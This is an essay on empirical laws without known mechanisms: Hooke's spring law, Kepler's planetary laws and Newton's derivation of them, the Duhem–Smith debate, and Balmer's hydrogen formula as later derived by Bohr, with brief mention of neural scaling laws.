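# Empirical laws without a known mechanism: why some fitted curves extrapolate and others fail

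## What is an empirical law without a known mechanism?

An empirical law is a relation between quantities that researchers found by measurement rather than deduced from a theory. Many such laws began as curves fitted to data before anyone knew why the curves had that shape. Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion began this way in the seventeenth century. So did the neural scaling laws of the twenty-first, which relate an AI model's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. People use these curves well beyond the range of the original measurements. Some have held over enormous ranges, and others have failed badly. What separates the two groups, and how much should we trust a curve before anyone has explained it?

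Philosophers and physicists call an empirical law without a known mechanism phenomenological. Such a law is a formula that describes how measured quantities vary together. It lacks a mechanism, meaning the parts, forces or processes that produce the pattern and from which one can derive the law's form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) uses the gas law as its example. From that law one learns that a balloon always expands when heated, but not why. It expands because the gas molecules move faster and hit the rubber harder. The gas law still explains something, since "because it got warm" is a correct answer when someone asks why a particular balloon expanded.

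Deriving a fitted curve's form from the mechanism matters a good deal, because an account of particles that would fit any curve equally well gives no extra reason to believe the one that was fitted.

### A spring, measured and then explained

A weight hung on a coil spring stretches it, and twice the weight stretches it twice as far. The English experimenter Robert Hooke published this rule in 1678, in a treatise reprinted in a bilingual edition, Hooke (2024), *Lições ... Da Mola*. He needed little more than a nail, a coil of wire and a scale pan. Weights in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 pulled the pan down in eight equal steps. He found the same proportion in a watch spring that turned a light brass wheel, a straight wire twenty to forty feet long, and a piece of dry wood fixed at one end. He then boldly extended the rule to all springy bodies, including hair, silk, bones and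 glass.

In modern notation the law is F = kx, where F is the applied force, x the change in length and k a constant. The Physics Hypertextbook's *Springs* points out that k is a property of a particular spring, not of a material, so it has to be measured for each spring. The formula does not describe what the spring is made of or explain why it pulls back. Hooke himself wrote that all attempts so far to explain springiness had been "very insufficient".

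The explanation that physicists give today starts from atoms. UNSW's *Young's modulus, Hooke's law and material properties*, a teaching page from the University of New South Wales, sets it out. Atoms in a solid repel each other strongly when something pushes them together and attract each other when something pulls them slightly apart. At one spacing the two forces balance, and there the energy is at its lowest. Goshen College's *Hooke's Law* supplies the short piece of mathematics that turns this into a spring. Call the energy U, the spacing r and the balance point c. Close to c,

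U(r) ≈ U(c) + ½ U″(c) (r − c)²

The slope term drops out because the slope is zero at the bottom of a valley. The force is minus the slope of the energy, which gives −U″(c)(r − c). This is Hooke's law, with the curvature of the valley as k.

This derivation explains why Hooke could list so many materials, since it requires little more than a smooth energy minimum. It also shows where the law stops holding, which the formula F = kx alone does not, because the terms left out of the approximation grow with the stretch. UNSW's example uses the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for the forces between atoms. Calculating the next terms for this potential gives a pull about 1% weaker than Hooke's law predicts when the atoms are a thousandth farther apart than at rest, and about 10% weaker when they are a hundredth farther apart. Past roughly 11%, the pull starts to fall and the bond begins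 to break. A coil spring can lengthen by far more than 11% because the coil spreads the change out. UNSW notes that the steel does not stretch or compress by more than one percent anywhere in the spring.

A law's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which it holds to a stated accuracy. The accuracy has to be part of the definition because the range depends on it. Hooke's law, for example, holds for a given bond over a range ten times narrower if the error limit is 1% instead of 10%.

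### Cartwright's distinction

In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, an essay from her 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that the fundamental laws physicists use to explain things explain a lot but are false as descriptions. She holds that a phenomenological law, such as a fitted formula, more accurately describes what happens in the situation it is tailored to.

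Cartwright's main example is gravity. According to Newton's law, the force between two bodies is Gmm′/r², where m and m′ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. But if the bodies also carry electric charge, this formula does not give the total force between them. Inside an atom, the electric force is so much stronger than the gravitational one that the formula is not even approximately right about the total. Adding "if no other forces are at work" makes the law true, but useless for most of the situations that anyone wants to explain. Cartwright concludes that there is a trade-off between truth and explanatory power.

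The obvious reply is that both forces are present and add up. Cartwright answers that only the total force really occurs and that the components are a device of calculation. This is a strong metaphysical claim to base on an example about addition, and other philosophers have resisted it. Needham (1991), in *Duhem and Cartwright on the Truth of Laws*, accepts most of her account of how physicists work but reads the law of gravity as a statement about what the force would be if gravity acted alone. On that reading, the law can be true of charged bodies too. Hoefer defends the traditional view that true fundamental laws govern matter everywhere, and calls Cartwright's arguments flawed.

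The part of Cartwright's case that bears on fitted curves holds despite this dispute. Engineers do work with phenomenological laws such as Fick's law of diffusion (1855), Fourier's law of heat flow and Ohm's law of electric current. An engineering colleague of hers estimated that the available methods of statistical mechanics, the deeper theory, could not handle 90% of engineering systems. The fitted laws are accurate, but that accuracy comes with narrower scope. Needham's example is the van der Waals equation for gases, which improves on the ideal gas law by adding two constants that differ for every gas.

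These laws can fail even within their own field. Fick's law predicts the flow of a substance from differences in its concentration. If one end of the liquid is warmer than the other, the temperature difference also drives a flow (the Soret effect), so the unmodified law gives the wrong answer. Cartwright uses this example herself, so her praise of phenomenological laws applies only to conditions like those in which they were established.

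Needham also noted a problem with Cartwright's term "phenomenological law". Such laws are supposed to be both non-explanatory and accurate, but the ideal gas law seems non-explanatory without being especially accurate. It is better to drop accuracy from the definition, since a formula that describes without explaining can also describe badly.

In later work, Cartwright argued that a regularity requires a "nomological machine", which is a fixed enough arrangement of parts, in a stable enough environment, whose repeated operation gives rise to regular behaviour (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*). A spring on a nail is clearly a nomological machine, but it is much less clear whether an industry or a growing population is one.

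### Three curves, and what it means to fit them

A law's functional form is the type of curve it uses. Hooke's law, for example, is a straight line through zero. Most of the famous fitted laws use one of three forms.

A power law is a relation y = a·xᵇ. Doubling x multiplies y by the same factor, whatever the starting value of x. On ordinary axes the graph is usually a curve. On logarithmic axes, where 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced, it is a straight line, because log y = log a + b·log x. The exponent b sets the line's slope, and the coefficient a sets its height. Hooke's law is a power law with exponent 1.

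An exponential is a relation y = a·eᵇˣ, where e is a constant, about 2.718. Adding a fixed amount to x multiplies y by a fixed factor, as with money at compound interest. A growing exponential gets steeper as x increases on ordinary axes, is a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and bends upward when both axes are logarithmic.

The hyperbola y = C/(x₀ − x) becomes infinite at a finite value x₀. For example, if you push a piston a distance x into a closed tube of air of length L and keep the temperature steady, the pressure rises as 1/(L − x). On ordinary axes the curve is almost flat at first and almost vertical at the end. A logarithmic vertical axis would straighten an exponential, but it doesn't straighten this curve. Plotting 1/y against x does, and the line falls to zero at x₀. Hooke counted air among his springy bodies, and he was about right for a small push,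 because the beginning of the hyperbola is nearly a straight line. The pressure never reaches infinity, because the tube bursts or the air stops behaving like a simple gas.

Fitting means choosing a functional form and then finding the numbers (a and b, say) that bring the curve closest to the data. A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value the law gives. The usual fitting method is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. Random scatter in the residuals is a good sign, but a run of positive residuals followed by a run of negative ones suggests that the form is wrong, even when each residual is small.

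Predicting inside the range of the data is interpolation, and predicting beyond it is extrapolation. The table shows how different the two are for three curves that pass through the same two points, at x = 1 and x = 2.

| Functional form | Formula | x = 1 | x = 1.5 | x = 2 | x = 2.5 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | y = x | 1 | 1.50 | 2 | 2.50 | 3 |
| Exponential | y = 2ˣ⁻¹ | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
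| Hyperbola | y = 2/(3 − x) | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4.00 | infinite |

A measurement with a 10% error could hardly distinguish the curves at x = 1.5, but their values are far apart at x = 3.

More data would settle that contest, but some failures can't be revealed by more data from the same range. UNSW's page includes photographs of a spring under known forces. The points follow Hooke's line until the spring is about 10 cm shorter than at rest. Beyond that, larger forces hardly shorten it further, because the coils have met. Someone who stopped measuring at 8 cm could have fitted an excellent line, with no sign in the residuals that it would soon fail. Looking at the gaps between the coils would have revealed the limit, because even that gives some crude knowledge of the mechanism.

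### "No mechanism" is a matter of degree

Hooke proposed a mechanism for his spring law. Right after complaining about other people's explanations, he suggested that the particles of all bodies vibrate and that bodies hold together when the sizes and speeds of their particles are in harmony. Hodoba Eric (2018), in *The Capture of Spring*, treats this theory as the heart of Hooke's treatise. Physicists later abandoned the theory but kept the spring law.

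Sixty-one years later, in 1739, the question was still open, and the natural philosopher J. T. Desaguliers reviewed the rival explanations in *Some Thoughts and Conjectures concerning the Cause of Elasticity*. Some people explained elasticity by attraction between particles alone. Desaguliers objected that this works for a plucked string but fails for a bent sword blade. The particles on the inner side of the bend have moved closer together, so attraction would hold the blade in its bent shape, as happens with a plate of lead. He preferred particles with poles, like tiny magnets, that both attract and repel. He could use them to explain why a blade springs back and why it breaks if bent too far, but he did not derive Hooke's proportion from them, so they gave little support for the form of the law.

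Desaguliers was also content to leave attraction and repulsion themselves unexplained, as first principles. Every mechanism eventually relies on something it does not explain. The modern account goes much deeper, yet UNSW describes the repulsive part of its Lennard-Jones formula as just a convenient function that rises steeply enough, so the explanation of one phenomenological law contains another. Hooke's law does not depend on that choice of function, since any smooth energy minimum would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on mechanisms observes that a truly fundamental law has, by definition, no mechanism. Lacking a mechanism therefore cannot be a defect in itself, since that would make the deepest laws of physics the least trustworthy.

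A good fit also doesn't reveal which mechanism is at work. Steel and rubber both resist stretching, but largely for different reasons. Rubber's long molecules have many more ways to be kinked than to be straight, so they tend to stay kinked, and stretching works against that tendency. When heated, most ordinary solids expand, while polymers such as rubber often contract. A steel spring and a rubber one could therefore follow the same line on a graph of force against length, but behave differently when heated.

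### What can become of such a law

A phenomenological law can meet several fates, and sometimes more than one of them.

- **Theorists derive it and correct it.** In the strict sense found in lecture notes from LSE, one law reduces to another when it follows from it by deduction. Hooke's law does not quite manage this, since what follows from the atomic forces is a curve that his straight line matches only near the resting point. Kepler's laws of planetary motion had the same fate at Newton's hands.
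- **Its users confine it to a domain.** A physics wiki at MIT describes Hooke's law as a parameterization valid only for small deformations, and adds that this hardly reduces its usefulness, because engineers want to keep their structures within that range anyway.
- **People keep it going.** Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, lasted for decades while an industry worked to meet it.
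- **It breaks.** The Titius-Bode law, a number pattern in the distances of the planets from the Sun, anticipated two discoveries and then failed. A hyperbola fitted to two thousand years of world population gave an infinite number of people in 2026.
- **It turns out to be partly an artefact of fitting.** With enough adjustable numbers, or enough freedom to choose which data to include, one can find a tidy formula for almost anything.

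Physicists fitted formulas to measurements of heat and light before they had the theory to explain them, and those formulas had more than one of these outcomes. Neural scaling laws are the most recent case, and nobody yet knows which outcome they will have.

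## How strong were Kepler's laws before Newton, and what did Newton change?

Kepler's laws are the standard example of a fitted formula that turned out well. Kepler was looking for physical causes from the start, and Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, implied that Kepler's laws were slightly wrong. Both parts of the usual story, that Kepler fitted curves to the data and Newton later explained them, are therefore too simple. Some researchers think deep learning is now repeating that story.

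The laws describe how the planets move around the Sun.

1. The ellipse law: each planet moves in an ellipse, a slightly flattened circle, and the Sun sits a little off centre, at a point called a focus.
2. The area law: the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun.
3. The third law: the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to go round once) is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun.

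The third law is a power law. The period grows as the distance to the power 3/2.

### Checking the third law

In his *Principia*, Newton listed the planets' periods alongside the distances Kepler had worked out. The table below uses those figures, with Earth's period and distance as the units.

| Planet | Period T | Distance a | T² | a³ | T²/a³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
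| Jupiter | 11.862 | 5.1965 | 140.7 | 140.3 | 1.003 |
| Saturn | 29.457 | 9.510 | 867.7 | 860.1 | 1.009 |

T² grows by a factor of almost 900 from Earth to Saturn, while the ratio in the last column changes by less than 1%.

Astronomers agreed closely about the periods but less closely about the distances. The French astronomer Ismaël Boulliau put Jupiter at 5.225 and Saturn at 9.542, which would change the last column to 0.986 and 0.999. For the law to hold exactly, the distances would have to be 5.201 and 9.540. Both values fall between Kepler's and Boulliau's, so the misfit looks like measurement error rather than a fault in the law. Venus is harder to explain this way, because both men put it about 0.1% too far out.

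In his lecture notes *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014), George Smith, a philosopher of science at Tufts University, assesses the evidence as it stood when Kepler died in 1630. He describes the third law as a formula fitted to a small number of cases, with no argument to rule out another formula that might fit about as well. The law could have been a numerical coincidence, as the Titius-Bode law later seemed to be, although the closeness of the fit counted against that. Kepler himself had no doubts and called the relation "absolutely certain and exact".

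### Kepler's physics

Of Kepler's three laws, the third comes closest to pure curve fitting. He reached the other two while looking for physical causes. The full title of his 1609 book, which Smith quotes in *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), describes a new astronomy "Based on Causation, or a Physics of the Sky". Kepler thought that the rotating Sun gave off a magnetic whirl that pushed the planets around. He took this push to weaken with distance, so that a planet should slow down as it moved away, and this led him to the area law. He also thought that each planet contained magnetic fibres, which the Sun attracted on one half of the orbit and repelled on the other, and he used this to explain why the orbit was not a circle.

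The historian Curtis Wilson argued in *From Kepler's laws, so-called, to universal gravitation* (1970) that Kepler's planetary theory was basically hypothetical. Kepler worked from the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations, which contained errors of 2 to 4 arcminutes. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.) These errors were too large for measurements of Mars's distance from the Sun to establish on their own that its orbit was an ellipse. Kepler could check the ellipse and the area law precisely only in combination, and he had deduced the area law from a mistaken theory of forces. Before the *Principia*, astronomers spoke of "Kepler's hypothesis". Smeenk and Schliesser, in *Newton's Principia*, credit Leibniz with first singling out "Kepler's laws", in 1689, perhaps to raise Kepler's standing at Newton's expense.

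Newton wrote in 1686 that Kepler had known the orbit was oval and had guessed that it was an ellipse. Smith thinks this is unfair. Kepler's triangulations did show that Mars's orbit was an oval, and once he assumed the area law, the data on Mars favoured an ellipse over other ovals. But Smith agrees that this worked only for Mars. Tycho's data could not distinguish the other planets' ellipses from off-centre circles, because the orbits are so nearly round. Mercury's orbit is 2% narrower than it is long, Mars's less than half a percent, and those of the other planets then known less than 0.2%. So Wilson and Smith disagree less than they seem to. Kepler had derived the ellipse and area laws partly from bad physics, tested them together on one planet, and extended them to five others.

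Kepler had a physical explanation for the third law too, but he added it afterwards. He took a planet's period to be proportional to

(path length × quantity of matter) / (magnetic strength × volume)

The length of a planet's path grows with its distance r from the Sun, and Kepler thought the Sun's magnetic strength fell as 1/r. Matter divided by volume is density, so in his account the period should grow as r² times the planet's density. To make the period grow as r^(3/2), he needed the planets' densities to fall as 1/√r, but nobody could measure those densities at the time. If the exponent had been 1.4 or 1.6, he could have explained it just as easily with a different rule for density, so his explanation was not evidence for 3/2.

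### Rival constructions

Smith's *Closing the Loop* compares the seven ways of calculating planetary orbits that Newton knew of by about 1680. All seven used ellipses and were accurate to within about five arcminutes. They differed mainly in how they calculated a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time. Kepler and the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks used the area law. Boulliau and Thomas Streete used a geometric construction, Vincent Wing tried two other methods, and Nicolaus Mercator added another. Streete's tables were the most accurate overall.

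One reason for avoiding the area law was that it made the calculations miserable. It leads to the equation

M = E − e sin E

where M is proportional to the time since the planet passed a reference point, e measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle, and E is an angle that fixes the planet's position. An astronomer knows M and wants E, but no finite algebraic formula gives it. Kepler had to close in on the answer by repeated approximation.

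These rivals show that the data did not single out the area law, but the rivals were less independent of it than their number suggests. Smeenk points out in *Cosmology and Physical Astronomy in Newton's General Scholium* that Mercator showed Boulliau's construction works because it approximates the area law. A simpler rule, in which the planet moves at a constant angular speed about the empty focus of its ellipse, did not fit Tycho's observations of Mars. According to Wilson, it was widely known by 1670 that any rule used with the ellipse had to come close to Kepler's.

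Horrocks and Streete were confident enough in Kepler's third law to treat it as exact, and they calculated the planets' distances from their periods instead of relying on direct measurements. This was a sound choice. Kepler's own distances differed from modern values by between 0.01% for Mars and 0.38% for Saturn.

### Jupiter's moons, and ours

Kepler first tested the third law on bodies other than the planets by using the four moons that Galileo found around Jupiter in 1610. With the astronomer Simon Marius's figures, the law held only to within about 30%. A century later the astronomer James Pound measured the moons' distances from Jupiter with a micrometer on a long telescope, and Newton used the results in the 1726 edition of the *Principia*.

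Newton also gave a table comparing the distances that earlier astronomers had observed for all four moons with those the law predicts. Pound's figures are weaker confirmation than they look, because he had measured only the outer two moons. The other two distances were calculated from the moons' periods using the law itself. The two measured moons do fit extremely well. The squares of their periods are in the ratio 5.44 to 1, and so are the cubes of their distances.

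Kepler's laws described the Moon much less well than the planets. The third law relates bodies that circle the same centre, so it could not be applied to a single moon. The other two laws fit the Moon badly. The long axis of its orbit rotates by about three degrees every month and so makes a full turn in nine years. Kepler tried two models of the Moon's motion, and both were far less accurate than his model of Mars. He correctly suspected that the Sun and the Earth were both acting on the Moon, but he could not derive the irregularities in its motion from his magnetic physics. None of the seven methods in Smith's list worked for the Moon either.

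### Deriving the third law

The derivation is short if the orbit is a circle. A planet of mass m moving at speed v in a circle of radius r needs an inward force of mv²/r, or it will fly off in a straight line. It travels a distance of 2πr in each period T, so v = 2πr/T, and the force it needs is 4π²mr/T². Now suppose that the Sun, of mass M, supplies this force through gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance. Then

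4π²mr/T² = GMm/r²

T² = (4π²/GM) r³

This is the third law. The planet's mass has cancelled out, so Kepler's rule about densities is unnecessary. The exponent is no longer arbitrary either, because it follows from how gravity weakens with distance. If gravity fell as 1/r³, T² would grow as r⁴.

In the 1660s Newton worked backwards from the third law to an inverse-square force. By 1684 Christopher Wren, Edmond Halley and Robert Hooke also had good reason to suspect such a force, but they could not show how it related to elliptical orbits. Newton proved that an inverse-square force towards one focus is enough to produce elliptical motion. He also proved that the area law holds for any force that always points at a fixed centre, however its strength varies with distance. Smeenk and Schliesser note that this gave the area law a special standing among the methods astronomers had been using.

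The calculation above treats the Sun as fixed. But the attraction is mutual, so both bodies circle their common centre of gravity, as Newton, in *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, showed. The modern version in LibreTexts' *Kepler's First and Third Laws from Newton's Law of Gravitation* starts from the sizes of the two orbits. If r is the distance between the bodies, the planet's own circle has a radius of only Mr/(M + m). Using this radius for the planet's motion, and the full distance r for the force, gives

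(4π²m/T²) × Mr/(M + m) = GMm/r²

T² = 4π²r³ / (G(M + m))

So T²/r³ is not quite the same for every planet. Jupiter has about 1/1047 of the Sun's mass, so its value is about 0.1% lower than a very light planet's. Kepler could not have noticed this difference. In the table above, errors in the distance make Jupiter's value 0.3% too high.

The formula also let Newton calculate Jupiter's mass relative to the Sun's. For bodies circling the Sun, a³/T² is about 1 in the table's units. For Jupiter's outermost known moon, a is 0.01251 and T is 0.04569, so a³/T² is about 0.00094. Jupiter's mass is therefore about 1/1067 of the Sun's. Newton gave this same figure, which is within 2% of the modern one.

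Newton could work out densities from masses and diameters, and so test the rule that Kepler had needed. Under Kepler's rule, Earth should be about 2.3 times as dense as Jupiter, but Newton found that it was more than four times as dense.

### Duhem's objection

Newton said he had derived the law of gravity from the phenomena, and many people have taken this to mean that he deduced it from Kepler's laws. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that Newton cannot have done so, because the law of gravity contradicts Kepler's laws.

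If Kepler's laws were exactly true for motions measured from the Sun, the only force on each planet would point toward the Sun and weaken with the square of the distance. But under Newton's law of gravity, every body attracts every other. Jupiter pulls on Saturn, and both pull on the Sun. Duhem concluded that Kepler's laws "are necessarily false" if Newton is right, because these extra forces disturb the orbits and keep the planets from following the laws exactly.

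Newton knew about the conflict and calculated its size. When Jupiter and Saturn are closest, the distance between them is about 4/9 of Saturn's distance from the Sun. Newton estimated that the Sun is 1067 times as massive as Jupiter, so Jupiter's pull on Saturn at that point is (9/4)²/1067, or about 1/211, of the Sun's. In the same passage, he wrote that the orbits would be ellipses if the Sun were at rest and the planets did not act on one another.

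Duhem had a second argument, which does not depend on this contradiction. Kepler's laws are only approximate, so infinitely many laws of force besides Newton's agree with them to within the errors in Tycho's data. Newton also had to assume his laws of motion in order to speak of forces at all, and nobody had yet tested those laws thoroughly. Duhem thought the real support for Newton's law of force came later, when astronomers calculated the perturbations (the small departures from Kepler's orbits) and compared them with observations.

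### Smith's reply

Smith accepts much of this. He says Newton could strictly deduce only that the law of gravity held to a high approximation over a limited period, which for the planets' motion around the Sun ran from about the 1580s to the 1680s. But he thinks Newton understood this limit and built his argument to cope with it.

The phrase *quam proxime*, "very nearly", occurs 139 times in the *Principia*. Newton took care to use inferences that still work when their premises are only very nearly true. For instance, suppose that a force varies as the distance to the power n. In a nearly circular orbit, the angle from one farthest point to the next is then

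360° / √(3 + n)

If n is −2, the angle is exactly 360° and the orbit keeps the same orientation. If n is −2.016, the angle is about 363° and the orbit slowly turns. So an orbit that barely turns implies a force that is very nearly inverse-square.

The ellipse does not support the same kind of inference, because a force that increases in proportion to distance also produces an ellipse. The attracting body is then at the centre instead of at a focus, but those two points almost coincide in a nearly circular orbit. This is a problem for Duhem's account, in which Newton infers the inverse-square law from the ellipse. According to Smith, Newton never inferred it that way.

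Newton still went beyond his evidence when he took the law of gravity as exact and universal. He defended this step with a rule that conclusions drawn by induction should be treated as exactly or very nearly true until new phenomena force a correction. Smith sees this as a research strategy. If the law of gravity is exact, the area law would hold exactly for a planet subject only to the Sun's pull, and none of the rival constructions would. Any steady departure from the area law must then have a physical cause, which astronomers can look for. The residuals of an ordinary fitted curve are less informative, because they may only show that someone chose the wrong functional form.

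Jupiter and Saturn are Smith's best example. Kepler wrote in 1625 that their motions seemed to be drifting, and that it would take centuries of observation to understand why. Newton expected a disturbance that repeated about every nineteen years, each time Jupiter overtook Saturn, but that did not account for the drift. In 1785 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found the explanation. Saturn goes a little more than two thirds of the way around its orbit from one time Jupiter overtakes it to the next. Because the orbits are not circles with the same centre, the pulls before and after each meeting do not quite cancel, and the direction of the small remainder depends on where the planets meet. For about 450 years, two out of every three meetings fall on the same side and the remainders add up. Then the balance shifts to the other side. The whole cycle takes nearly 900 years and displaces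 Saturn by up to 60 arcminutes, twice the width of the full Moon.

The discovery of Neptune followed the same logic. By the mid-1840s, Uranus was 2 arcminutes from its calculated position. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found one. They could see the discrepancy clearly only because they had already accounted for the larger effects of Jupiter and Saturn. Each effect they explained let them test the theory against smaller discrepancies.

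Smith requires a proposed cause to have other effects that someone can check, which stops astronomers from rescuing any theory by inventing a hidden body whenever a calculation fails. Neptune met this condition because it was visible through a telescope and also disturbed Saturn. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and nobody could find a cause that met the condition. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, explained the discrepancy.

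Duhem and Smith both give most of the credit to the perturbations. Smith has the better account of how the testing worked, because calculation and observation hardly ever agreed completely. He finds only one period in three centuries without a widely recognised discrepancy, the roughly thirty years after 1788. If any disagreement refuted the theory, astronomers would have had to abandon it almost at once. But Duhem is right that the evidence in 1687 was compatible with far more alternative laws of force than it was after Laplace's work and the discovery of Neptune.

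### What the derivation added

By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers using Newton's theory could predict the planets' positions to within 2 or 3 arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute), about a hundred times better than with Kepler's rules. The theory also showed when those rules hold. They hold closely when two bodies orbit each other and everything else pulls on them only weakly. The third law in its original form also requires one body to be much heavier than the other. The planets nearly meet these conditions.

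The Moon does not follow Kepler's laws closely, because the Sun disturbs its orbit too much. Newton admitted in the *Principia* that he could not bring some of the Moon's irregularities "under any certain rule". His calculation also gave only half of the observed turning of its orbit. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut first proposed adding a term to the law of gravity, but then carried the calculation further and found that the original law gave the right answer.

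Kepler's laws offered little guidance about new kinds of bodies. Kepler thought that comets moved in straight lines, and his early theory of the solar system implied that there could be only six planets. In November 1680 a bright comet moved towards the Sun and disappeared, and in December a comet appeared, moving away. Nearly all astronomers thought that these were two comets, but John Flamsteed, England's Astronomer Royal, suggested that they were the same one. Newton objected at first, but he later showed that an inverse-square force would carry a single comet around the Sun and out again. The same force accounted for the tides and for the motions of both planets and comets, although comets cover a much wider range of distances and some orbit in the opposite direction. When Clairaut later predicted the return of Halley's comet, he included the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn to explain why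 its period of about 75 years was irregular.

### A law without a mechanism

Newton explained Kepler's laws with gravity, but he could not explain what caused gravity. The leading alternative, from the French philosopher René Descartes, did offer a mechanism, in which a whirlpool of fine matter carried the planets around the Sun. But it gave no reason to expect Kepler's laws, and Newton argued that a whirlpool could not produce them. Comets were also a problem for Descartes's theory, because some moved against the current.

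Some readers still objected that Newton had not explained what caused the force. Régis, a French reviewer, complained that Newton had given a mechanics of the heavens and not a physics. Newton replied in the second edition of the Principia, in 1713, that he had shown the force was real and would not "feign hypotheses" about what lay behind it. He left open whether the cause was material or immaterial.

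Newton's laws of motion required every real force to be an interaction between two bodies, each acting equally on the other. The pull of a large body also had to be the sum of the pulls of its parts. These requirements constrained the law of gravity but did not explain how one body pulls on another across empty space.

Newton's law was therefore phenomenological too, and physicists relied on it for more than two centuries. In Einstein's theory, gravity comes from the curvature of space and time, and Newton's law is a very good approximation when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. Smith points out that when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's, astronomers kept everything they had learned about which details of the solar system affect the planets' motions, including Neptune's pull on Uranus and the 900-year cycle of Jupiter and Saturn.

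## What happened to the fitted formulas of heat and light?

Nineteenth-century physicists measured heat and light in great detail but knew almost nothing about the inside of an atom, so they often had a good formula decades before they had an explanation. A formula for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off turned out to be right. A rule about how much heat it takes to warm a solid held only above a certain temperature, which differs between solids. A law for the radiation of hot bodies failed four years after its publication, although two physicists thought they had derived it. Quantum theory eventually explained all three results.

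### Hydrogen's lines

Thin hydrogen gas glows when an electric current passes through it, and a prism splits the glow into separate bright lines. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured four of these lines very exactly. The Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* (1885), gave a formula for their wavelengths:

λ = B × n²/(n² − 4), with n = 3, 4, 5 and 6

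Balmer first noticed that the wavelengths of hydrogen's four visible lines were 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of a constant B, which is 3645.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). When he rewrote 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32, the numerators became the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator was 4 less than its numerator.

| n | Formula (ångströms) | Measured | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
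| 3 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 | Ångström |
| 4 | 4860.80 | 4860.74 | Ångström |
| 5 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 | Ångström |
| 6 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 | Ångström |
| 7 | 3969.65 | 3969 | Vogel |
| 8 | 3888.64 | 3887 | Vogel |
| 9 | 3834.98 | 3834 | Vogel |
| 10 | 3797.5 | 3795 | Vogel |
| 11 | 3770.2 | 3769 | Vogel |

Balmer had never heard of a line at n = 7, and he wondered whether his formula was not general. A professor he knew then told him that Vogel and Huggins had already measured that line and several more in the ultraviolet. The formula had correctly predicted lines that Balmer had not used to make it, which is called novel prediction.

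Vogel's figures are all slightly lower than the formula's. Balmer blamed differences between observers, with good reason. Five observers had put the red line, n = 3, anywhere from 6559.5 to 6565.6, a wider spread than any misfit in the table. He calculated the wavelengths up to n = 17 and left observers to check whether the formula held that far.

Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, derived the formula 28 years later. He started from Ernest Rutherford's picture of the atom, in which electrons circle a small, heavy nucleus. According to the accepted theory of electricity, a circling electron should give off energy continuously and spiral into the nucleus. Bohr assumed that this does not happen in certain orbits, which he picked out with a constant, h, that Max Planck had introduced in 1900. Pulling the electron out of orbit number n then takes an energy of

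W = 2π²me⁴/(n²h²)

where m is the electron's mass and e its charge. Bohr also assumed that an atom gives off light when its electron drops from one orbit to another, and that the light's frequency f is the energy difference divided by h. For a drop to orbit 2, this gives

f = (2π²me⁴/h³) × (1/4 − 1/n²)

Balmer's formula has the same form as Bohr's once wavelengths are converted to frequencies. Fitting it to the measured lines gives a constant factor of 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second. Bohr calculated 3.1 × 10¹⁵ from the electron's mass m, its charge e and Planck's constant h, which other physicists had measured by other methods. The gap is about 6%, but the factor depends on the cube of h, so a 2% error in h alone would account for it.

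Balmer's formula extrapolated very well to higher values of n, but his generalisation of it was wrong, and Bohr's derivation corrected it. Balmer had suggested replacing the 4 in his formula with other square numbers while keeping B the same. With 9, this puts the first line of a new series at about 8,330 ångströms. Bohr's formula puts it at about 18,750, in the infrared, and matches a series that Friedrich Paschen had already observed.

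Bohr could also explain why the series seemed to stop. Astronomers had seen 33 lines in the light of some stars, but nobody had seen more than 12 in a laboratory tube. The width of the orbits grows as n², and at n = 33 the orbit is as wide as the gap between molecules in a gas at about a forty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, so a denser gas has no room for it.

### Fowler's objection

Astronomers had found similar spectral lines in the star ζ Puppis and attributed them to hydrogen. In 1912 the British spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced them in a tube of hydrogen and helium. Bohr's formula did not predict them for hydrogen, so he attributed them to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. The helium nucleus has twice the charge of the hydrogen nucleus, which multiplies the factor in the formula by 4.

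Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr answered by dropping the assumption that the nucleus stands still, as Newton had done for the Sun when he corrected Kepler's third law, according to the American Institute of Physics history page *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*. The calculation then uses mM/(m + M) in place of the electron's mass m, where M is the mass of the nucleus. This lowers hydrogen's factor by about one part in 1,800 and helium's by one part in 7,300, and the ratio becomes 4.00163. Wavelengths published in 1897 would have given 4.0010 or 4.0001, depending on which column of the table one used, so they could not have tested the correction.

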